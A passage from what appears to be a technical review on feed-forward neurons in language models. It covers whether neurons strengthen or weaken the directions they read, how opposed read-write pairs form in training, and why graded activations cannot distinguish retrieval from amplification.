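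Ablating strengthening neurons one at a time could also underestimate their importance, because several may add to the same direction. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers removed almost all the other neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons, 0.68 with only the strongest and 0.06 with all six. But removing the strongest neuron and keeping the other five barely changed the predictions. A fair test would therefore have to remove groups of strengthening neurons that write along similar directions.

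## Neurons that subtract what they detect

Strengthening neurons dominate the early-middle layers of gated models, judging by their weights. Researchers have known about neurons that do the opposite since at least 2021, when a team at Anthropic noticed some whose write vectors point strongly against their read vectors and suggested that they might delete information.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found similar behaviour by recording only whether each neuron was active in OPT, a family of ungated models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Some neurons in the early layers respond to one particular token or short phrase. These neurons promote likely next tokens and also remove information about the current token from the stream. This makes sense because the stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token, but the model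 has to predict the next one. Larger models had more of these detectors.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the cosine between read and write vectors in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are also ungated. Among neurons that activate often, most had nearly opposite read and write vectors, and the paper did not explain why. It also describes "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. The name refers only to a neuron's output, so a suppression neuron is a weakening neuron only if it also detects the tokens it suppresses. Some probably do, because suppression neurons tend to activate when a token from their set is plausible but not certain.

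### The "again" neuron

In gated models, a neuron can strengthen what it detects on some inputs even though its weights suggest that it weakens it. Gerstner and Schütze found an example in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a neuron whose write vector promotes "again" while its gate vector and its other read vector both point roughly towards "not again", with a cosine of 0.72 between them. The readings in this table are made up, but the last column describes the texts on which each combination of signs was strongest.

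| Gate reading | Other reading | Activation | Effect on "again" | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.52 | Adds it | No clear pattern |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | Subtracts it | The next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | Subtracts it | No clear pattern |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | Adds it | "Again" is often the next word, for instance after "once" |

A negative reading means the stream contains some "again". In the first two rows, the neuron weakens what its read vector detects, as expected from its weights. In the last two rows, the gate reading is slightly negative, so Swish reverses the sign and the neuron strengthens what it detects.

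The last row is the easiest to interpret. "Again" already ranks high there, and the neuron raises it further. But the activations in this row are much smaller than those in the first two, so a list of the neuron's strongest examples would leave them out.

A weakening neuron can also promote a word that was missing. A neuron in layer 29 of the same model detects that "these" is absent from the stream and that words like "today" and "nowadays" are likely. It then adds "these", which fits the phrase "these days". This counts as weakening because adding "these" reduces the "not these" that the neuron detects.

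### From one neuron to the whole block

Oh and colleagues measured how common weakening is, which we can't judge from examples like these. Their measurement didn't involve interpreting any tokens. They trained ungated models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on web text, and also measured released models, including OLMo-1B, GPT-2 and Pythia.

Their starting point is what happens to a block's output when the stream changes by a small amount δ. The output changes by about Jδ, where J is the block's Jacobian, a d × d matrix of slopes. It is a sum over neurons:

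J = Σᵢ wᵢ r̃ᵢᵀ

Here r̃ᵢ is the gradient of neuron i's activation with respect to the stream before normalisation. For an ungated neuron, it is the read vector multiplied by the slope of the nonlinearity and adjusted for normalisation. The block's gain along a unit vector v, defined earlier without normalisation, becomes vᵀJv. A negative gain means that the block writes less v when the stream contains slightly more v.

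The shuffling test, in which the real pairing beat all 999 random ones, uses a score for how symmetric this matrix is:

C(J) = Σⱼₖ Jⱼₖ Jₖⱼ / Σⱼₖ Jⱼₖ²

The score C is 1 if J equals its transpose and −1 if J equals minus its transpose. Suppose one neuron reads the first axis and writes −0.5 along it, and another reads the second axis and writes 0.4 along it. J then has −0.5 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C is 1. If the neurons swap write vectors, the first writes 0.4 along the second axis and the second writes −0.5 along the first. The diagonal is now zero, and C is (−0.5 × 0.4 × 2) / (0.25 + 0.16), or about −0.98. The read and write vectors are the same in both cases, so C changes only because they are paired differently.

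In the 124-million-parameter models, the matching of large read vectors with large write vectors explains little of why the real pairing scores higher. When Oh and colleagues shuffled write vectors only among neurons with similar write lengths and similar activity, the real pairing kept 99% of its advantage.

The symmetry score can't distinguish strengthening from weakening. In the example, it would still be 1 if both neurons strengthened what they read. Oh and colleagues therefore also compute a signed number for each neuron, its pairing coordinate:

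mᵢ = r̄ᵢ · wᵢ

The effective reader r̄ᵢ is the average of r̃ᵢ over many inputs. If mᵢ is negative, the neuron is "opposed", meaning that, on average, when the input contains more of what the neuron reads, the neuron writes against it. The two neurons in the example have coordinates of −0.5 and 0.4, and both fall to zero after the swap.

### How much of the block is opposed

In the three models with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of all neurons were opposed, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons per block with the largest absolute coordinates, 98.5% were opposed. The 83.2% figure comes from only eight positions in text, too few to reliably determine the sign of a weakly coupled neuron. Oh and colleagues also report about 95%, apparently from 4,096 positions.

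These figures depend only on the sign of the cosine, so a neuron with an average cosine of −0.01 counts as opposed. Gerstner and Schütze required a cosine below −0.5, and by that standard fewer than 4% of the neurons in OLMo-7B weaken what they read. The coupling is also very uneven. In each block, 3% to 12% of the neurons account for half of the total squared coupling.

For a whole block, the gain depends only on the symmetric part of J. The eigenvectors of this part are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the gain along its direction. From the fifth block to the twenty-first of 24, negative eigenvalues account for more than nine-tenths of the sum of squared eigenvalues, compared with about half when the pairs are shuffled. In OLMo-1B, a gated model, the share exceeds 97% in all but the last two blocks. The imbalance is smaller by count, with 52% to 84% of the eigenvalues negative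 in the first 19 blocks of the 405-million-parameter models. The blocks therefore amplify some directions, but less strongly than they oppose others.

A neuron that subtracts what it detects does not necessarily detect a word and lower that same word's score. Oh and colleagues projected each neuron's effective reader and write vector onto the vocabulary. In just under a quarter of neurons, the 16 tokens that the reader most promotes included at least one of the 16 that the write vector most suppresses. That is far more than the roughly 0.5% expected from random lists, but most neurons had no overlap. There are clear examples in models trained on particular kinds of text. In a model trained on books, one neuron responds to women's names and titles and suppresses "her" and "she". In a model trained on children's stories, one responds to words about eating and suppresses "eat" and "hungry".

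### Training creates the pairs and repairs them

The opposed sign appears early in training. In the 405-million-parameter models, which trained for 15,470 steps, 56% of neurons were opposed after 100 steps and 97% after 1,000. In five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, the strongest pairs in a typical middle block became opposed after about 200 steps, when their coupling was only 1% of its final size. The coupling then grew for thousands of steps without changing sign.

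Ordinary word order seems to be necessary for strongly opposed pairs to form. When Oh and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in the training text, small models learned little beyond how common each token is, and the pairs did not form. They then cut the text into short chunks and shuffled only the chunks. With chunks of two tokens, the coupling of the strongest neurons reached a tenth of its normal value. It passed half with four tokens, reached nine-tenths with 16 and was normal from 32 onwards. Opposition therefore depends on the model learning to use nearby context, and not only on gradient descent and the shape of the network, although other properties of ordered text could also matter.

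In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the write vectors of a small model partway through training and then continued on the same data. If neuron A received neuron B's write vector, that vector turned over the following steps towards the one A has in an undisturbed copy of the model, while A's read vector barely moved. When the researchers shuffled the read vectors instead, the write vectors again moved more, adapting to their new read vectors. A neuron's read vector therefore largely determines the write vector it learns.

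However, the repair was incomplete. After the three earliest of the four shuffles, the loss returned to within 0.004 nats of the undisturbed model's, but the regrown write vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.6 with the originals. Evidently, different pairings can support equally good predictions.

### Effects on later blocks and on token scores

Opposed neurons often don't suppress the words they detect. To find out where their output goes, Oh and colleagues examined all 294,912 neurons in the three larger models. For each neuron, they measured how its output at its strongest activations changes the readings of later neurons and how much it directly changes the scores of next tokens. They compared the change in scores with the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens, because a neuron that changes scores by much less than this gap is unlikely to change the prediction on its own.

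About 71% of neurons push against their own effective reader and change what later blocks read, but have hardly any direct effect on token scores. Another 8% move the scores by more than a quarter of the gap, and five in six of these are in the last quarter of the blocks. About 10% have a small effect, below this cutoff. Most of the rest handle material such as numbers, dates, citations and non-Latin scripts. Vocabulary projection therefore describes the direct effect of only a small minority of neurons well, which may partly explain why the early work on read and write vectors found so few matches in lower layers.

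The cutoff is arbitrary. The share of neurons above it is 10.6%, including some that handle special material, but it would be 16.8% with the cutoff at 20% of the gap and 7.0% at 30%. The size of each effect comes from measurements, but language models assigned the final categories. A second language model agreed with 92% of the assignments at this level of detail. The largest class, 29% of all neurons, contains those for which the annotating model found no clear trigger.

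To see how long a contribution lasts, the researchers scaled each neuron's activation up and down by half and recorded the response in every later block. In the next block, the contribution affected about 1,800 of the 4,096 neurons, and the response was almost exactly what they would expect if the contribution stayed in the stream. About 60% of the predicted response remained four blocks later, and about 20% after twelve blocks. Later blocks therefore partly cancel what earlier ones write. For the most strongly coupled neurons, less than a tenth of the direct effect on the correct token's score remained, so attributing scores directly to such a neuron would be badly misleading.

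### Why the two studies disagree about the sign

Gerstner and Schütze found positive cosines in the early-middle layers of 12 gated models, whereas Oh and colleagues found negative coupling almost everywhere. The two studies used mostly different models, but both included OLMo-1B, so the choice of models alone can't explain the conflict. In OLMo-1B's first block, about 0.5% of neurons are opposed when measured with the raw weights, compared with about 99.5% when measured with the effective reader.

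Unlike a raw read vector, an effective reader includes the gate, the slope of the nonlinearity and the normalisation. The table shows how often the two measures give a neuron the same sign.

| Model | Type of block | Same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | Ungated | 99% |
| 405 million parameters | Ungated | 96% |
| Small model with 12 blocks | Ungated | 78% |
| Model with ReLU as its gate function | Gated | 97% |
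| OLMo-1B, early blocks, after 4 billion training tokens | Gated | 80% |
| OLMo-1B, early blocks, at the end of training | Gated | 17% |

The two measures disagree because of the sign reversal from nearly closed gates. Gating alone doesn't cause the disagreement, since the measures agree when the gate function is ReLU, which can't be negative. In the first quarter of OLMo-1B's blocks, the share of neurons whose gate is closed on average rose from 18% after 4 billion training tokens to 84% at the end of training, while agreement fell. When Oh and colleagues left out contributions from positions where the gate reading was negative, agreement returned to 90–92% in every gated model they measured. According to Oh and colleagues, the sign reversal is also described by Gerstner and colleagues in a 2026 follow-up that credits weakening neurons with "outsize influence".

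Normalisation could also reverse the sign. Suppose the stream points along the first axis, and a neuron reads (1, 0.5) and writes (1, −0.5). The dot product of its weights is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the neuron appears to strengthen what it detects. But normalisation makes it insensitive to growth along the stream's current direction, so its effective reader is proportional to (0, 0.5). The dot product becomes −0.25, which makes the neuron opposed. Such reversals must be uncommon in the two larger ungated models, where the effective reader includes the normalisation and still gives the same sign as the raw weights for at least 96% of neurons. In OLMo-1B, the raw sign combined with the average state of the gate predicts the effective sign for 79% to 100% of neurons, depending on the block, which leaves few signs for normalisation to explain.

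Sign reversals can also occur in ungated models. GELU slopes slightly downwards for inputs below about −0.75, so a neuron whose pre-activation is usually in that range activates less when its read direction is more strongly present. This probably explains why the two measures differ by 35 percentage points on the share of opposed neurons in GPT-2's first block.

For OLMo-1B, the two studies conflict mainly about the first few blocks, where most gates are closed on average. From block 4 of 16, most neurons are opposed even in their raw weights, with 60% to 80% opposed in the middle blocks. Most neurons in these blocks also remain opposed without the effect of negative gates.

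However, some of the difference between gated and ungated models looks real. In ungated models with four to twelve blocks, Oh and colleagues found almost no strengthening neurons near the input, but a quarter to a half of the neurons in the second half of the blocks were strengthening by their weights. Gerstner and Schütze found the reverse in gated models, where the weights go from strengthening in early blocks to weakening in later ones. It is unclear how far the explanation for OLMo-1B applies to the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models in their study, because Oh and colleagues did not compute effective readers for those. If the gates of these models' early neurons are usually open, the raw weights could describe those neurons correctly.

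### What subtraction might be for

Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces opposed pairs. There are several plausible reasons, and more than one could be true.

One possible explanation is that the model removes information it no longer needs. The current-token detectors in OPT fit this idea, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that weakening neurons carry out the residual sharpening in the last layers, though their 2025 study did not test this. The most direct evidence comes from attention heads. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes a four-layer transformer in which later heads consistently remove what an earlier head wrote. Showing that feed-forward neurons do the same would require finding a component that uses a direction before a neuron removes it, then checking whether keeping the direction harms the prediction.

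A weakening neuron could also correct interference between overlapping features. Suppose features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and A is present with strength 5. The stream then has a component of 0.5 along B even though B is absent. A neuron that subtracts 0.5 along B removes this component and reduces the component along A only from 5 to 4.95. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the "again" neuron sometimes does this, when the stream points towards "not again" for unrelated reasons.

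A neuron that reads only B responds the same way to interference as to a weak but real B, so it would erase both. A gated neuron could avoid this by using its gate to detect A. One could test this by comparing the neuron's response to the same reading along B with and without A in the stream, but neither study did.

A third possible purpose is to keep the stream stable. Every block adds to the stream, so without negative feedback an early error could grow as later blocks respond to it. A block with a gain of −0.5 along some direction halves a disturbance in that direction. Some measurements fit this idea. In one of the 405-million-parameter models, 373 of the 381 strongly coupled opposed neurons made the stream shorter on average, and in OLMo-1B 162 of 243 did. In the deletion experiments, removing the damping along the direction shared by a block's readers did by far the most harm. But later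 blocks learned to work with a damped stream, so they might fail without the damping whatever its original purpose. Negative gain also doesn't guarantee stability, since a gain of −3 turns a disturbance of 1 into a larger one of −2.

Some evidence also suggests that opposed neurons keep the model from falling back on common words. Oh and colleagues reversed the write vectors of the 16 most opposed neurons in each block. The model's predictions shifted towards common tokens, and the loss rose by 0.20 nats per token more than when they reversed other neurons with similar activity and size. Reversing strengthening neurons produced no clear shift towards common tokens. The effect might be related to the importance of word order. In a text with shuffled tokens, the best possible prediction is how common each token is, so moving away from it would not improve a model's predictions. Reversing a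 write vector makes the neuron add what it used to subtract, which is a bigger change than removing the vector, so the experiment may exaggerate the neurons' normal role.

The pairing may be partly a by-product of training and matter less than its regularity suggests. In the smallest models, Oh and colleagues compared shuffles that changed a block's weights, slopes and outputs by similar amounts. Shuffles that did more damage to the Jacobian's symmetry raised the loss by only 0.004 to 0.009 nats more than the others. This difference appeared in all six models they tested, so the pairing does seem to help, but only slightly after accounting for the general disruption that shuffling causes.

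## What graded activations can and cannot show

Retrieval and amplification differ in how a neuron's write vector relates to the direction it reads. Comparing the two takes some care, so it would be convenient if activations alone could settle the matter. There is a tempting argument that they can:

1. Looking something up is all-or-nothing, because an entry in a table either matches the query or doesn't.
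2. Amplification is a matter of degree, because a stronger signal going in means a stronger signal coming out.
3. The activations of feed-forward neurons vary continuously with the strength of the pattern they detect.

Graded activations do not show that feed-forward neurons amplify, and on-off activations would not show that they look things up. The main reason is that a neuron's activation depends only on what it reads, while the dispute is about what it writes. Gradedness does bear on other questions, such as whether a block picks out one stored item or blends many.

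### One set of activations, two write vectors

An ungated neuron's activation is φ(r · x), a formula that doesn't contain the write vector w. Suppose that a GELU neuron reads the France direction, and that we can make it write either more France or Paris, with the two directions at right angles:

| France in the input | Activation | Output if w is France | Output if w is Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
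| −1 | −0.16 | −0.16 of France | −0.16 of Paris |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 of France | 0.35 of Paris |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 of France | 0.84 of Paris |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.95 of France | 1.95 of Paris |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 of France | 4.00 of Paris |

The neuron amplifies France if it has the France write vector and France grows relative to the rest of the residual stream, but it retrieves Paris if it has the Paris write vector. Its graded activations are identical in both cases.

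In a full model, too, replacing a neuron's write vector doesn't change that neuron's activation at any position in a fixed text, because its MLP block receives only what earlier layers and the attention block in its own layer have written. Activations in later layers can change, and so can any text the model then generates. A gated neuron's activation also stays the same, since it depends on two read vectors and not on the write vector.

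Training complicates this a little. If e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, one training example contributes the following gradient to an ungated neuron's read vector:

∂L/∂r = φ′(r · x) (w · e) x

The write vector therefore influences which read vector the neuron learns, and activations and write vectors can be statistically linked in trained models. In the GLUScope data, for example, neurons whose weights look like those of strengthening neurons have open gates less often. But finding such a link requires examining the weights, and this one concerns how often a neuron is active, not how gradually its activation rises.

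Real blocks also contain both kinds of neuron. Gerstner and Schütze found more orthogonal-output neurons than conditional strengthening neurons in OLMo-7B, where all neurons use the same smooth activation function. Since the orthogonal-output neurons have graded activations but don't amplify, graded activation doesn't imply amplification.

### Lookup by degrees, amplification by switch

The premise that lookup is all-or-nothing comes from dictionaries and databases, and it is false of the memories that feed-forward blocks resemble. If a linear associative memory W holds only the key k, of length 1, and the value v, then

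W(αk) = αv

Halving the strength of France in such a memory's input halves the strength of Paris in its output. This can help when earlier layers leave it unclear whether a text is about France or Belgium, because the memory can return some Paris and some Brussels, and later context can determine which is right.

Amplification, for its part, can be all-or-nothing. A neuron that adds a fixed amount of "review" whenever "review" exceeds some threshold still writes more of what it detects. Two ReLU neurons with bias terms can produce nearly this behaviour. If s is the strength of "review" in the input, let one neuron write "review" and the other write its negative, so that together they add

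ReLU(10(s − 1)) − ReLU(10(s − 1) − 1)

The sum is 0 when s is below 1, and 1 when s is above 1.1. At s = 2 the two activations are 10 and 9, and at s = 3 they are 20 and 19. The pair therefore adds an on-or-off signal even though each neuron's activation is graded.

On-off neurons can also combine to produce a nearly graded output. For example, if ten of them have thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each writes a tenth of the same vector, their combined output grows in small steps as the input rises. So even a reliable finding about single neurons would not establish whether the block as a whole responds in a graded way.

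### Selecting one item or blending many

The choice of activation function does affect how a memory combines its entries. Suppose an input matches three read vectors with strengths 2, 1 and 0, and the matching part of the input then doubles:

| Matches | Softmax weights | ReLU activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 4, 2, 0 |

In the softmax memory, a stronger input shifts weight towards the best match while the total stays at 1, so the memory returns almost exactly one stored item when the input is strong enough. The ReLU block does not normalise its activations, so doubling the input doubles the output and keeps the proportions at two to one. In both designs, what the memory returns depends on the stored values. If each value were a copy of its key, both would write back what they detected.

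ReLU removes some unwanted matches. For N random keys in d dimensions, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) approximates the ratio of noise to signal as N/(2d). The factor of 2 makes sense because about half of the unrelated keys have a negative dot product with the input, and ReLU sets those matches to zero. A block of the usual width has N = 4d neurons, so the noise would be twice the signal. A block with random read vectors and one item per neuron therefore couldn't isolate a single item using ReLU alone.

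Trained read vectors aren't random, and thresholds can make a ReLU block much more selective. If a bias term subtracts 1.5 from each match in the example, the activations become 0.5, 0 and 0, leaving only one item. Whether real blocks select or blend is therefore an empirical question, and the number of active neurons is relevant to it.

Evidence of blending would suggest that the block doesn't work like a table with one entry per fact, but the block could still be retrieving facts. The constructed memories discussed earlier spread each fact over many neurons and still return the right answer.

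### How many neurons are active

Geva and colleagues' 2020 study of key-value memories found that hundreds of ReLU neurons per layer were active on a typical text. The number falls towards layer 10, where their annotators began to see more semantic patterns than shallow ones. This may be because any given text has less to activate neurons that respond to topics than neurons that respond to common words.

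Gated models look different at first, because Swish and GELU almost never give exactly zero. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, directly compares gated and ungated neurons within the same experts. Half of each expert's parameters belong to SwiGLU neurons and half to ungated neurons with squared ReLU, which squares positive readings and sets negative ones to zero. In a model with 1.03 billion parameters, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations on held-out text were exactly zero, compared with practically none of the SwiGLU activations.

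Both groups receive the same input and add to the same stream, so exact zeros mostly reflect the activation function and are poor evidence that one group retrieves and the other amplifies. Active squared-ReLU neurons also respond by degrees rather than like switches, since doubling a neuron's reading quadruples its activation.

The zeros also leave many neurons active, rather than selecting a single item. Each expert has 432 squared-ReLU neurons, about 62 of which are active on average. Four experts process each token, so roughly 250 of these neurons contribute to a layer's output, along with the SwiGLU neurons.

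A more useful measure is how many activations a model can do without. Ge took an ordinary SwiGLU model of the same size and kept only the largest activations in each expert:

| Activations kept, of 576 | Share removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0% | 13.97 |
| 346 | 40% | 13.99 |
| 288 | 50% | 14.02 |
| 204 | 65% | 14.18 |
| 144 | 75% | 14.55 |
| 115 | 80% | 14.96 |

Removing half of the activations does little damage, although almost none of them were zero. The damage grows gradually as more are removed, with no sharp boundary between neurons that are on and neurons that are off.

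Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on released models. They kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the total magnitude, and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy on nine tasks. In Gemma 3 this share rose with size:

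| Model | Neurons per layer | Removable share | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | About 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 59% | About 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | About 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | About 5,600 |

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. Thousands of active neurons per layer is far more than looking up one entry would require. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds on sparsity, so a better method for choosing neurons might need fewer. The share of neurons that could be removed also varied considerably between tasks, and in the largest Gemma model it was 84% after instruction tuning.

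A small gate value doesn't reliably turn a neuron off in these models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove 52% of the complete activations but only 28% of the gate values. One reason is that a small gate value may multiply a large reading along the other read vector, so the product can still matter.

Sparse activation is compatible with both retrieval and amplification because how often a neuron activates depends on how rare the pattern it detects is. Most texts don't lead to "review", so a neuron that amplifies "review" should be inactive most of the time. A neuron that retrieves Paris from France should also be inactive most of the time.

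### When output tracks input strength

When an ungated neuron has a strongly positive reading, its output is roughly proportional to its input. A gated neuron's activation combines two readings, so how strongly either direction is present can't be determined from the activation alone. For example, a gate reading of 2 and another reading of 1 give an activation of about 1.76, as do a gate reading of 1 and another reading of 2.41.

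If one direction raises both readings, the response can be steeper than proportional. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this in Llama 2 7B, in a study of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the stream at a few tokens. The study traces them mainly to feed-forward blocks. On the tokens concerned, Swish behaves almost like the identity function, so each neuron's activation is approximately

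a ≈ (g · x)(r · x)

If the component of x along the relevant direction doubles, both factors double and the activation quadruples. The paper calls such a block a "directional quadratic amplifier". The output does track input strength, but the paper uses "amplifier" to describe the size of the response, which is large in particular output coordinates. For the block to amplify in the sense used in this report, those coordinates must overlap with the input direction that triggers the response. A block could respond just as steeply while writing something entirely different from what it detects.

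### What weak activations mean

A neuron's weak activations often have different causes from its strong ones. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) summarises evidence that tokens at higher activation levels are more alike in meaning, but that the categories a neuron responds to still overlap across levels.

Haider and colleagues report a cleaner separation between topics in sets of labelled texts. For each topic, the values of a single coordinate followed a roughly normal distribution. The distributions for different topics overlapped little in the most relevant coordinates and heavily in the less relevant ones. In GPT-2, distinct distributions emerged only from about layer 5 or 6.

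They used this to erase topics more precisely. For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ on a topic, they intervened only when its value was within τσ of μ, where τ sets the width of the range. This reduced damage to other topics by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in Llama, compared with disabling the whole coordinate. The values therefore contain information that an on-off record would lose. But these were coordinates of hidden states, which have no activation function or write vector of their own, so the result may not carry over to feed-forward neurons.

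There is a simple reason to expect weak activations to be more mixed. Suppose a neuron's read vector has a cosine of 1 with "review" and 0.3 with each of 20 other concepts. If each concept appears alone with strength 3, "review" gives a reading of 3 and any of the others gives 0.9. A reading near 0.9 could then have 20 different causes, while a reading near 3 usually means "review". (Four of the other concepts together could exceed it, but this is rare if features are sparse.)

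When a neuron activates weakly, for whatever reason, it adds a smaller multiple of the same vector, so later blocks don't receive a different signal even if the weak activation has a different meaning. Graded activations do limit the harm from false matches. An on-off neuron with a low threshold would add as much for a faint resemblance as for a clear match, and one with a high threshold would miss weak but genuine signals. A graded neuron adds only a little when the match is poor. This is an advantage whether the neuron writes "review" or a word associated with reviews, so we can't use gradedness to tell which one it writes.

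### Negative activations

An on-off description usually treats everything below zero as "off". *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* does not analyse Swish separately, on the grounds that it behaves much like ReLU. This approximation may be good enough for estimating noise in a memory, but the range where the two functions differ is important for some neurons.

GELU returns about −0.17 for a reading of −0.75 and about −0.004 for a reading of −3, while ReLU returns zero for both. A GELU neuron can therefore respond differently to two inputs that both give negative readings, by subtracting a small multiple of its write vector for one and almost nothing for the other.

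*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* shows how much negative readings can matter. The researchers set only the negative readings to zero, in neurons whose readings had a distribution far from normal. Such neurons tend to give very different readings for similar inputs. In gated models, they changed only the gate readings. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 5% was enough to double it in Qwen3 8B.

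General damage probably doesn't explain the loss of grammatical ability. To raise perplexity as much as altering the targeted 1% of neurons did, the researchers had to alter 20% to 50% of the neurons with the most ordinary distributions, depending on the model. This left grammar mostly intact, but it raised Llama's average error on eight benchmarks of other abilities by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the targeted 1%.

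To see what one such neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates, the researchers also took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both readings were negative but one was much more negative than the other, so recording the neuron only as active or inactive would have erased the distinction.

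So the model relies on how far "off" at least some neurons are. This doesn't show that they are amplifiers, because telling "for" from "the" is detection, and the study didn't compare what these neurons write with what they read. Models with ReLU have no negative activations but still learn grammar, so they must draw such distinctions another way.

### On-off routing in GPT-2 Small

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) compares on-off and graded activations most directly. Balogh argues that feed-forward blocks make binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing, and that the signals they process are continuous. Most of the evidence comes from the 3,072 GELU neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, measured on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

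Balogh first fitted the best linear approximation to the block, Wx + b, and measured how far the block's real output was from it. He counted the 25% of tokens with the largest error as needing nonlinear processing. He then tried to predict two things from the activations of eight neurons, either in full or reduced to whether each activation exceeded 0.1:

| Prediction | On-off activations | Full activations |
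|---|---|---|
| Whether a token needs nonlinear processing (accuracy) | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Size of the block's output (R²) | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Balogh concludes that the routing decision is binary, and that the full activations add information about how large a correction the block makes. The evidence on correction size is clear, since the full activations explain 36% of the variance in output size and the on-off activations explain 22%.

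The routing result is weaker than it looks. Always answering that a token doesn't need nonlinear processing would be right 75% of the time, and both predictors beat this by only about four percentage points. Balogh also chose the eight neurons by how much their activation frequency differed between groups of tokens, which favours on-off features. The on-off values can be computed from the full activations, so a sufficiently flexible predictor with enough data could do at least as well using the full activations. Balogh used logistic regression, which can't take full advantage of them.

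He also found a neuron, N2123, that is active mainly when seven others are not. When none of the seven was active, N2123 was active on 94.7% of tokens and the block's output was 2.8 times as long as when all seven were active. When all seven were active, it was active on only 0.5% of tokens. None of 1,000 random groups of neurons with a similar mix of activity rates showed such a large difference, nor did an untrained model, so training evidently produced this pattern.

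Another of his statistics is less impressive. N2123 and each of the seven are 93% to 98% "mutually exclusive", meaning that when at least one of the pair is active, usually only one is. One pair scores 95.7%, but two independent neurons with the same activity rates would score about 89%.

Removing the whole block raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven neurons was active, compared with 10.1% where all seven were. Removing N2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group of tokens, and forcing it on where it would normally be off made no difference either. Balogh concludes that the neuron indicates when the block matters but doesn't control it.

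The pattern did not replicate in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. However, Balogh tested the neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and these have no particular relation to the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, he also tested layer 11, which is in the middle of that model instead of at the end. A fair replication would have to search each model for its own version of N2123. The pattern has so far been found only in GPT-2 Small, and we don't know whether it is specific to that model.

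Even a perfect replication would not show whether the block retrieves or amplifies. Balogh predicted how nonlinear and how large the block's output was, and neither quantity depends on the output's direction. Needing nonlinear processing isn't a sign of retrieval either, because a linear memory can retrieve Paris from France, and a nonlinear neuron can amplify "review".

### A dose-response experiment

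To distinguish the two readings, an experiment has to measure how the block's output changes with its input. One could vary the strength of a single direction in the residual stream and record the block's output along that direction and the directions associated with it.

The earlier formula for a block's gain along one direction extends naturally to two. Leaving normalisation aside, the effect of slightly more u in the input on the output along v is

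gain(u → v) = Σᵢ φ′(rᵢ · x) (rᵢ · u)(wᵢ · v)

The product of the first two factors is how much neuron i's activation changes as u increases, and we can measure it by recording activations. Only the last factor depends on the write vectors. If we swap the write vectors, the activations respond to u exactly as before, but the gain changes.

For France and Paris, the simplest cases predict the following:

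| What the block does | More France: output along France | More France: output along Paris | More Paris: output along Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves Paris from France | No change | Rises | No change |
| Amplifies both | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Suppresses both | Falls | No change | Falls |

Lyon and Rome would serve as controls. If a stronger France signal raises the score for Lyon as much as for Paris, the block adds something general about France, or perhaps French cities, rather than its capital specifically.

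Observing ordinary text isn't enough to distinguish retrieval from amplification, because France and Paris tend to occur together. Suppose one ReLU neuron retrieves Paris by reading France and writing an equal amount of Paris, while another amplifies Paris by reading it and writing half as much again. When both inputs rise by 1, the neurons' combined output along Paris rises by 1.5, which could come from retrieval, amplification or any mixture of them. Raising France alone by 1 increases the output by 1, and raising Paris alone by 1 increases it by 0.5, which separates the two contributions.

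Varying one direction while the other stays at zero would still miss some neurons. Take a gated neuron whose gate vector is France and whose other read vector and write vector are both Paris. It strengthens Paris only in texts about France. Its activation is 0 when either direction is at 2 and the other is at 0, but 3.52 when both are at 2. The experiment therefore needs a grid, for instance each of five strengths of France combined with each of five strengths of Paris.

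Two further problems could produce misleading results.

**Overlapping directions.** If France and Paris have a cosine of 0.6, adding 1 of France also raises the reading along Paris by 0.6. With f and p as the two unit vectors, one can avoid this by adding

(f − 0.6p) / 0.64

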